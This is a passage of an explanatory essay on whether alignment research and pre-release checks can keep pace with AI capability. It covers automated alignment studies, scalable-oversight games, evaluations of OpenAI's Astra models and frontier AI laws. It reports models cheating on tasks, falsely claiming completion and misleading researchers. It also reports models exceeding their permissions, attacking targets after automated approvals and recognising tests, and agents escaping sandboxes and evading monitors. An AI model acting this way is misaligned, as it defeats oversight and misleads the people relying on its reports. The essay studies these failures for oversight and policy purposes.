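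Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved results on every test and passed the check for damage to other abilities, though a second attempt might have produced one that did.

The agents' score is also the best of about 150 noisy results, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of 3 points (an invented figure), the best would look about 8 points better than it was. Luck of that size can't explain a 65-point lead on deception, but the chance to revise might explain it.

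The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine the results.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, it found training data that brought the model's Petri alignment score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. This resembles one small step of Garriga-Alonso's induction, in which each model helps to align the next. The two models are only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models gain that much in less than two months. The early version had also already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the same audit score that Chen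 and colleagues reported.

A good audit score is also weaker evidence of alignment than it may seem. After Anthropic's models broke into three companies during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't indicated misalignment this severe.

These results apply only to failures that researchers can already test for. Nobody has a test for a failure that will first appear in smarter-than-human AI, so an agent would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their fixes still work after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage of training that most worries Hubinger.

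### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables meets data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, and extra computing power for experiments. One author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference.

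Both authors rejected the papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But within ten hours they abandoned their most ambitious ideas because of small, unconvincing experiments, and they never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

A separate reviewing agent raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and it didn't recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways, but it spent its budget too quickly.

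Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. Still, the papers were so weak that mild reviewer bias probably didn't decide the outcome.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one existing approach. Trying variations like this can work well when there is a score to improve, but it is a poor way to find a new approach when the existing ones fail.

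### How much faster must alignment research become?

Capability research also includes open-ended work, so poor judgement in AI agents would slow it too. Whether alignment catches up depends on which kind of research gains more from AI. In the headroom illustration, capability doubles every 4 months and the assurance level every 12. If AI makes capability research k times as fast and alignment research a times as fast, the monthly change in headroom, in doublings, is:

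a/12 − k/4

Headroom stops shrinking only if a is at least three times k. Starting from one doubling of headroom:

| Speed of capability research (k) | Speed of alignment research (a) | Headroom gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 6 months |
| 2 times | Unchanged | 2.4 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | 3 months |
| 2 times | 4 times | 6 months |
| 2 times | 6 times | Never |

Doubling the speed of both kinds of research makes headroom run out in three months instead of six. The methods still fail at the same level of capability, about 2.8 times the starting level. Lawmakers and regulators would have half as long to respond, and their own work might not speed up.

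METR's staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. With k at 2, alignment research would have to become six times as fast. If people still do a share u of the original work at their old pace, research can't become more than 1/u times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. For research to become six times as fast, u can be at most one sixth, including the time people spend checking results.

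The required ratio of three comes from the invented doubling times of 12 and 4 months. If alignment has kept pace with capabilities so far, AI would need to speed up alignment research only as much as it speeds up capabilities research.

Chen and colleagues worry that AI agents will help alignment research less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and agents would need many of these long runs to study them.

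Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September essay for the company that he strongly expected the current speed of progress in capabilities to continue into recursive self-improvement, and he called for extreme caution.

### Research that looks finished when it isn't

Faster research doesn't help if nobody can tell whether its results are right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could lead people to release a misaligned system even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone.

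Alignment researchers eventually have to judge how much they can infer about the next model from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests. People often get such judgements wrong. If people train an AI by rewarding research they approve of, it will learn to produce convincing research, and its remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing.

AI can also make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent's choice of file name reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming.

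Current models already produce misleading work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch many of these errors today, but this will get harder as the work becomes more complex.

The agents in the two research studies behaved better. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the team reported came from those attempts. They caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught the error each time.

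Even a large collection of correct papers can mislead. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the results are independent, they reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and a scheming model would produce the same results as an honest one if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5 per cent, roughly a hundred times higher. AI could write a thousand more papers based on that assumption without reducing this chance much further.

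Scientists usually correct their errors because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research may lack this protection, because the first clear evidence of an error could be a disaster after release. Their case is weaker if early failures are small and recoverable, as Garriga-Alonso expects.

### Can a weaker system check a stronger one?

*Scalable oversight* is the attempt to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, often with help from other AI systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with four games in which one language model played the overseer and another played its opponent.

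They gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as chess players have. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9 per cent chance. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This let them estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

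| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would win Debate half the time, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than chance. The estimates allow for a chain of models of intermediate ability, each overseeing the next, and assume the best number of steps. Even so, the success rate generally falls further as the overseen system becomes stronger.

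Several detailed results are more encouraging. In every game except Backdoor Code, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but not at hiding them. The 10 per cent estimate extrapolates from a trend in the matches, where the strongest attackers won little more than half their matches against the weakest overseers. The models also deceived only because they were instructed to, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of whether people will keep control, but they show how much success can depend on the task.

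The more recent *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol with formal guarantees for supervising AI agents while they are in use. It complements the work of Engels and colleagues but doesn't replace their estimates of how success changes with the capability gap.

Faster AI development would also shorten the time between handovers from one generation to the next. If each handover has a 5 per cent chance of failing, as in the earlier example, and any failure is permanent, the chance that humans are still in control falls below half at the 14th handover. That takes a little under five years with a new generation every four months, and less than two and a half years if AI cuts the interval to two months.

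### Barak's case for layered engineering

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that an AI scientist will solve alignment with a single discovery. In his essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he argued that safety will require several layers of imperfect protection, as in computer security, and a lot of work to build them into AI systems. He wants researchers to use AI for this work without waiting until AI can do it for them.

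One of his examples is MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered data. Experts knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. A better method is of little use until people adopt it.

Barak also doesn't expect a clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. AI gains different abilities at different times, and competing companies use them as they arrive. He expects that by the time AI can do superhuman safety research, people will already rely on it in many settings where failures could do great harm. He therefore wants companies to always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety, similar to what OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team.

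If Barak is right, faster research will help less than its supporters hope, because people also need time to build and install protections. But his view also weakens the argument against the frontier bills, which is that a law can't require alignment because nobody has invented it yet. A law could require protections that already exist, such as monitoring.

Layers of protection work best when they fail independently. Three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of failures would let through only one in a thousand. A smarter-than-human system might find a single way around all three, and Barak's argument doesn't show that existing protections would stop it.

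### What would make the case convincing?

The case for automated alignment research would be much stronger if agents could succeed at the kind of task they failed when Kirgis and colleagues tested them. Researchers could give agents questions from dozens of unpublished alignment papers, including some on failures that have no established test, and ask the original authors to judge the answers. For the agents to succeed, the authors would have to accept most of the work without having guided them towards the important ideas.

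People would also have to catch the agents' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this by having one team tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. The second team would need to find nearly all the errors, even when the agent knew more about the subject than they did. The fixes would also have to keep working after long reinforcement learning and on the next, more capable model.

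Finally, companies would need to publish how much AI had sped up their alignment and capability research, and outsiders would need to check both figures. If doubling the assurance level had taken three times as long as doubling capability, alignment research would need three times the speed-up of capability research. If it achieved that over several generations, and people could reliably check the research, there would be good reason to expect alignment to keep up.

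## Have checks before release changed what companies do?

Unless alignment research catches up, protection depends on what companies do with the imperfect checks they already have. In August and September 2026, checks changed OpenAI's plans for two models. The company delayed GPT-6 Astra, restricted how much that model helps users with hacking, and shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training, but in response to incidents rather than scheduled checks.

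| Date in 2026 | What prompted the decision | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks |
| 7 August | Tests couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 3 September | Its own finding that Astra's safeguards were sufficient | Released Astra with restrictions |
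| After 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | Paused training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions in tests | Shelved the release |
| 1 October | Repairs to its research systems | Resumed training |

### Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, defines levels such as High and Critical and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach higher levels. One way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find flaws of every severity that are unknown to the software's makers and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

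Astra's first results were unclear. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Before it had a firm answer, OpenAI paused non-compliant work and monitored everything Astra did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

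In a further test, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser without suggesting any ideas. After 29 hours, it had an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The security firm Irregular also tested Astra on 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level, even though OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue for a lower rating.

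The check changed both when OpenAI released Astra and what most customers could do with it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. Under the restrictions on standard access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of a set of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders.

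### Astra's alignment

A model this good at hacking could also do damage without a malicious user, so OpenAI needed safeguards against what Astra might do on its own. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke rules much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The outside testers were less sure what such results meant.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. It found little misbehaviour but did not count this as substantial evidence that Astra was aligned. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in simulated security exercises. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the replies were automated. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

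OpenAI replied in the system card that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, and that this made the company "confident in still deploying" it. This argument has some force, because if OpenAI had held Astra back, customers would have kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved worse in most of the alignment tests. But Astra can do more damage when it misbehaves, so a lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't by itself make it the safer model.

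OpenAI added a second layer of protection, a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop the task. Some harm can still happen before the monitor reacts. The monitor also depends partly on written reasoning, which OpenAI had just found to be less revealing in Astra than in earlier models. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and wrote that "there is no substitute for this". Apollo had doubted the evidence for that alignment.

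Neither Apollo nor the institute could block the release. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain more of the tests' limits, including that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

Some of the most relevant outside evidence came more than three weeks after customers began using Astra. On 28 September the UK institute reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, had completed an attack of this kind in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). Astra may have attacked partly because it suspected a simulation,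 and it is also better at completing any attack it starts, but the comparison still points in the opposite direction from OpenAI's own.

### The shelved successor

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. She also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

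The failure was closely related to what OpenAI had been trying to improve. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In one test, the model tried to use a tool or service without the necessary permission. It was also more inclined to mislead people about what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described attempts to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

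OpenAI had a product ready that it expected to be a major improvement, and gave it up because of how it behaved in tests. This is the best evidence so far that an alignment evaluation can stop a release. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. A company would have no such reason to hold back a model that hid its aims and otherwise worked well.

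OpenAI doesn't appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of November, but Origo reported that the company may train the model's base further and build later models from it. By contrast, OpenAI deactivated the unnamed research model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). Withholding a model from release protects customers from it but doesn't remove the risks of keeping and using it inside the company.

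### Pauses in training

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work task by task to decide what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

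OpenAI changed its procedures as well as its schedule. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. When the monitor raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

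Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations after its models broke into three companies, and it paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI's second pause began after an agent got onto the internet on 20 September, and lasted 11 days. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is weaker than saying that no route exists.

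Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

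These pauses show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work at short notice and start again within weeks. They are weaker evidence for checks, because in each case the dangerous behaviour came first. An earlier warning had less visible effect. Between March and June, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without people knowing. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tool use in training and evaluation only after the July attack. METR's findings may have influenced other decisions that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

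### How much time testers get

Apollo's three days with Astra were not unusual. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, some testers said they were getting far less time with new models than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Many had to share a single connection to the model that limited how many requests they could make. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* collected these complaints and traced many of them to the fact that outside testing before release depends on the company's consent. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that testers therefore have to stay on the companies' "good side".

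Limits on requests matter because some failures are rare. Astra falsified data in only 0.17 per cent of Apollo's ordinary runs. If a tester could make only 500 runs, the probability of seeing no falsification at all would be:

(1 − 0.0017)^500 ≈ 0.43

That tester would have a 43 per cent chance of reporting a clean result. Apollo had fast access and could make tens of thousands of runs, so its main constraint was probably the time to study the results and design new tests.

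Good tests are also becoming expensive, a problem that a longer testing period wouldn't solve. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built from serious unpublished flaws. To make it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

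Short testing periods are easier to fix than evaluation awareness because they are partly a company's choice. A law could set a minimum period and require companies to give testers access quickly, but more time would not have stopped Astra from recognising Apollo's tests.

### What the companies now promise

Anthropic weakened its main written commitment in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

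The reasoning behind such a change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its training six months later, that summer, which was more cautious than dropping the pledge would suggest.

OpenAI's framework also says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Path to Astra* justifies the release on the ground that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and doesn't rely on that clause. But if a competitor released a similar model without such safeguards, OpenAI could apply a lower standard to its next model without breaking its own policy.

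In other respects OpenAI's rules became stricter during 2026. A new model now has to pass alignment evaluations before employees can use it widely, and OpenAI says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In August it wrote that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". But OpenAI made these changes itself and can reverse them.

### What the law has caused

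No public evidence shows that a frontier AI law caused any of these decisions. OpenAI attributed the delay and release of Astra to its own framework, and Jain attributed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to the company's standards for safety and alignment. Outside testing began before the laws. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations done in partnership with developers as early as March 2023, almost three years before SB 53 took effect.

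The law may still have played some part. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so a company that ignored a bad result could face a penalty as well as bad publicity. An outsider can't tell how much this influenced OpenAI's leaders.

California appears to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53 by the end of November. This is weak evidence that the law is unused, because the state can receive incident reports and make enquiries without announcing them. The state is also still deciding how to put the act into practice, and Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that its choices at this stage will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as centred on transparency and reporting, so even perfect compliance would mostly produce documents rather than cancelled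 releases.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request suggests that the act didn't clearly require such monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models had been in force for only a month when OpenAI released Astra, and *Path to Astra* doesn't mention them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. There was no federal frontier AI law at the time, and the investigation began after much of the conduct in question had happened.

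### When the result is unclear

OpenAI responded differently to two kinds of unclear result about Astra. When it couldn't tell whether the model had reached the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI assumed the model might have and slowed down. It had taken similar precautions in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology. But when Apollo couldn't tell whether Astra's good behaviour reflected alignment, OpenAI released the model with extra monitoring.

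One likely reason is that OpenAI had a remedy for doubt about hacking. It could restrict access, tighten security and train the model to refuse requests, and then test whether those measures worked. Nobody has a comparable remedy for doubt about whether alignment tests can be trusted. If OpenAI had been as cautious about alignment as it was about hacking, it might have had to hold Astra back indefinitely.

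The earlier example of a recognisable test shows why a policy for unclear results is important. In that example, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 20 to 19 per cent, and a failure raises it to 56 per cent. Suppose a company releases a model only if its chance of misalignment is below a fixed limit.

| Limit for release | No test | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Release | Release | Hold back |
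| 10% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

With a limit of 50 per cent, the test is useful because it stops the models that fail. But under either limit, the company makes the same decision after a pass as it would have made without the test. GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and OpenAI held it back. GPT-6 Astra's results were closer to an uninformative pass, and the decision on such a model depends almost entirely on where the company sets the limit.

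If more capable models are better at recognising tests, they will more often pass without showing how they would behave outside a test, and will less often fail in ways that developers can learn from. OpenAI has said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. When it released Astra, it had not said what that limit was.

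## What can a requirement achieve if nobody can show the system is safe?

A safety requirement can still be useful when nobody can show that a system is safe, depending on what it says should happen in that case. When tests can't settle whether a model is aligned, somebody still has to decide whether to release it. OpenAI made that decision itself for GPT-6 Astra, but a legislature can make it in advance by specifying what happens when proof is missing. Two laws that require the same tests can therefore lead to opposite results if one allows release without proof and the other forbids it.

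### What each duty does when proof is missing

Suppose a new model outperforms its testers and passes every alignment test, but the outside assessor can't tell whether it passed because it is aligned or because it recognised the tests. The table shows what would happen under the four kinds of duty in the frontier bills, and under a stricter rule like the one for medicines.

| Duty | If nobody can tell whether the model is aligned |
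|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in SB 53 | The developer publishes the inconclusive result and may release the model |
| Reasonable care, as in SB 1047 | The developer may release the model unless the state persuades a court that the risk is unreasonable |
| Outside audit, as in the FRONTIER Act | The assessor reports its doubts, and the bill doesn't specify what follows |
| Power to stop a model, as in the FRONTIER Act | The developer may release the model unless the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
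| Proof before release, as for medicines | Nobody may release the model |

A disclosure rule leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. Customers can refuse to buy the model and legislators can pass a stricter law, but the developer doesn't have to wait for either before releasing it.

The effect of a duty of care is harder to predict. A company that did what its rivals did has a good defence, but a court could decide that a sensible developer wouldn't release a model that nobody can check. The duty would then work like a ban, but the state would first have to bring a case and win it, and people might use the model for years in the meantime.

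The Secretary could act much faster with an emergency order, but an assessor's uncertainty probably wouldn't be enough for a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

A rule that demands proof of safety before release acts as a ban until somebody invents a method of proof, but it also gives companies a strong reason to invent one. A convincing alignment test would be worth all the income a company expects from the model, whereas under a disclosure rule a better test mainly finds more faults for the company to publish. Premise 3 is that a law can demand only what somebody knows how to do, but a law can also make it profitable to learn how to do something new. The same profit would tempt companies to present a weak test as a convincing one, so the regulator would have to be able to recognize a weak test.

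How much proof to demand depends on the stakes. Let m be the probability that a model would cause a disaster after release, B the benefit of releasing a model that turns out to be safe, and L the loss from a disaster. Release does more good than harm on average only if:

m < B / (B + L)

In the earlier example, a model that passed a recognisable test still had a 19 per cent chance of being misaligned. Suppose, for simplicity, that every misaligned model causes a disaster. If the loss is three times the benefit (L = 3B), the limit is 25 per cent and the developer should release the model. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the limit is 1 per cent and the developer should hold it back. The same test result can therefore justify opposite decisions. People who think society could recover from a failure will accept much more doubt than people who think it could not.

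### The case for imperfect laws

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) replied to three writers who accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe but opposed the bills meant to prevent one. Salib, a University of Houston law professor, is sceptical of most AI regulation, but he defended SB 1047 and an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which required developers to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" precautions against an unreasonable risk of disaster.

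Critics had called such words vague. Salib answered that every law contains vague terms, and that a broad standard has an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions. This partly answers premise 3, because a legislature that requires reasonable care doesn't have to name a method. Once one company adopts a better method, a court can ask why the others didn't.

Salib mainly argued that critics were comparing these bills with a better law that nobody was offering. He expected no federal action soon, and thought four years was far too long to wait when AI had gone from useless chatbots to elite programmers in about that time. Eighteen months later, three states have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress still hasn't. New York's final RAISE Act, however, requires less than the version he defended.

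Gary Marcus supported SB 1047 in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, even after late amendments had weakened it. He complained that the state could now basically use the bill only after something very bad had happened, which is slightly too harsh, because the Attorney General could still have asked for a court order beforehand. He also expected companies worth billions to argue their way around "reasonable care", but he thought the bill would make executives consider their legal position earlier. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan told him that negligence law already applied to AI developers, but can't deter people who don't know that it does.

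Marcus also valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers, which doesn't depend on a working alignment test. An employee who sees managers ignore a warning can report it even if nobody can say how dangerous the model is. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and a law that made such warnings easier to report could have helped.

Marcus feared that if the bill failed, people would conclude that the technology industry always wins and stop trying. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but California passed SB 53 a year later, so the defeat was less discouraging than Marcus expected. Legislators can also strengthen a weak law later. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September Newsom ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill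 to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

These are good reasons to prefer a weak law to none. They apply most clearly to today's systems, whose failures people can notice and correct. For smarter-than-human AI, a weak law helps indirectly, and only if legislators use what they learn to pass a stronger one in time.

### Does a weak law create false assurance?

A weak law could do harm if it persuaded people that somebody had dealt with the problem. Newsom, Westover and Sheffield all made versions of this argument. In a letter that Marcus quotes, Senator Wiener also warned that if SB 1047 passed, legislators would be tempted to say "Great, AI has been taken care of", though he was thinking mainly of other problems, such as deepfakes.

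The charge is right only if people take more risk because of the law and the extra risk outweighs the protection. Suppose a required audit cuts the rate of serious failures by 10 per cent, but customers give the model 20 per cent more dangerous work because it has a certificate. The number of failures then rises by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If customers gave the model only 5 per cent more dangerous work, the number would fall by 5.5 per cent.

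There seems to be no documented case of a frontier AI law leading people to trust a model too much. Lawmakers haven't relaxed since California enacted SB 53. Illinois has required audits, members of Congress have introduced several stricter bills, and the lead lawmakers behind three state laws have asked companies to do more than those laws require. The public isn't reassured either. Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, cites polls in which 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

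This is weak evidence against the charge, because the incidents of 2026 would have alarmed people with or without the laws. Probably few customers have heard of SB 53, let alone read a report published under it. A federal licence would be much more visible, so the strictest kind of rule could create the most false assurance. A regulator would protect people well if it kept refusing unproven models, but if it gave in to pressure and approved them, those models would have the government's authority behind them.

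To measure the effect, researchers could offer corporate buyers the same AI agent and ask which company systems they would let it control. They would tell one group nothing about testing, a second that the agent had passed an audit required by law, and a third that it had passed but that the audit couldn't detect a model that recognises tests. If the third group was much more cautious than the second, lawmakers could prevent much of the false assurance by requiring auditors to state what their tests would miss. Apollo Research voluntarily made such a statement for Astra.

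### The case for waiting

In *The Timing of AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that SB 1047 was premature. He wanted to wait for clear evidence that models could cause a catastrophe. He thought lawmakers could then write a bill that fitted the actual danger, and the evidence would probably prompt the federal government to act. He considered it better suited to the job than California. He also objected to the precedent of regulating a new technology for almost entirely speculative risks.

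Many of SB 1047's supporters replied that it would be too late by then. Ball answered that this is true only if all of the following happen.

1. Models go from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe in a single leap.
2. Nobody controls those models properly, because a developer publishes them or guards them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
3. Governments remain indifferent throughout, for perhaps 6 to 18 months.

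Ball found the leap the most believable of these. He doubted that models would be uncontrolled, because companies can monitor how customers use a model and cut off those who misuse it. He doubted even more that governments would stay indifferent. During the pandemic the federal government took control of much of the economy within weeks, and it could use the Defense Production Act to seize an AI company's computers if it felt threatened.

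Events in 2026 support part of this. The danger first became obvious in incidents that people recovered from, and members of Congress introduced a bill within days of learning who had attacked Hugging Face. But Ball's list left out two things that mattered. He discussed control in terms of people misusing models, whereas the July attack came from the conduct of OpenAI's own agents during a test. A government can also fail to act for reasons other than indifference. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that his administration has issued an executive order ruling out mandatory licences for new models.

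The harm from waiting depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months. A law that took effect then would apply to systems very different from the ones that prompted it.

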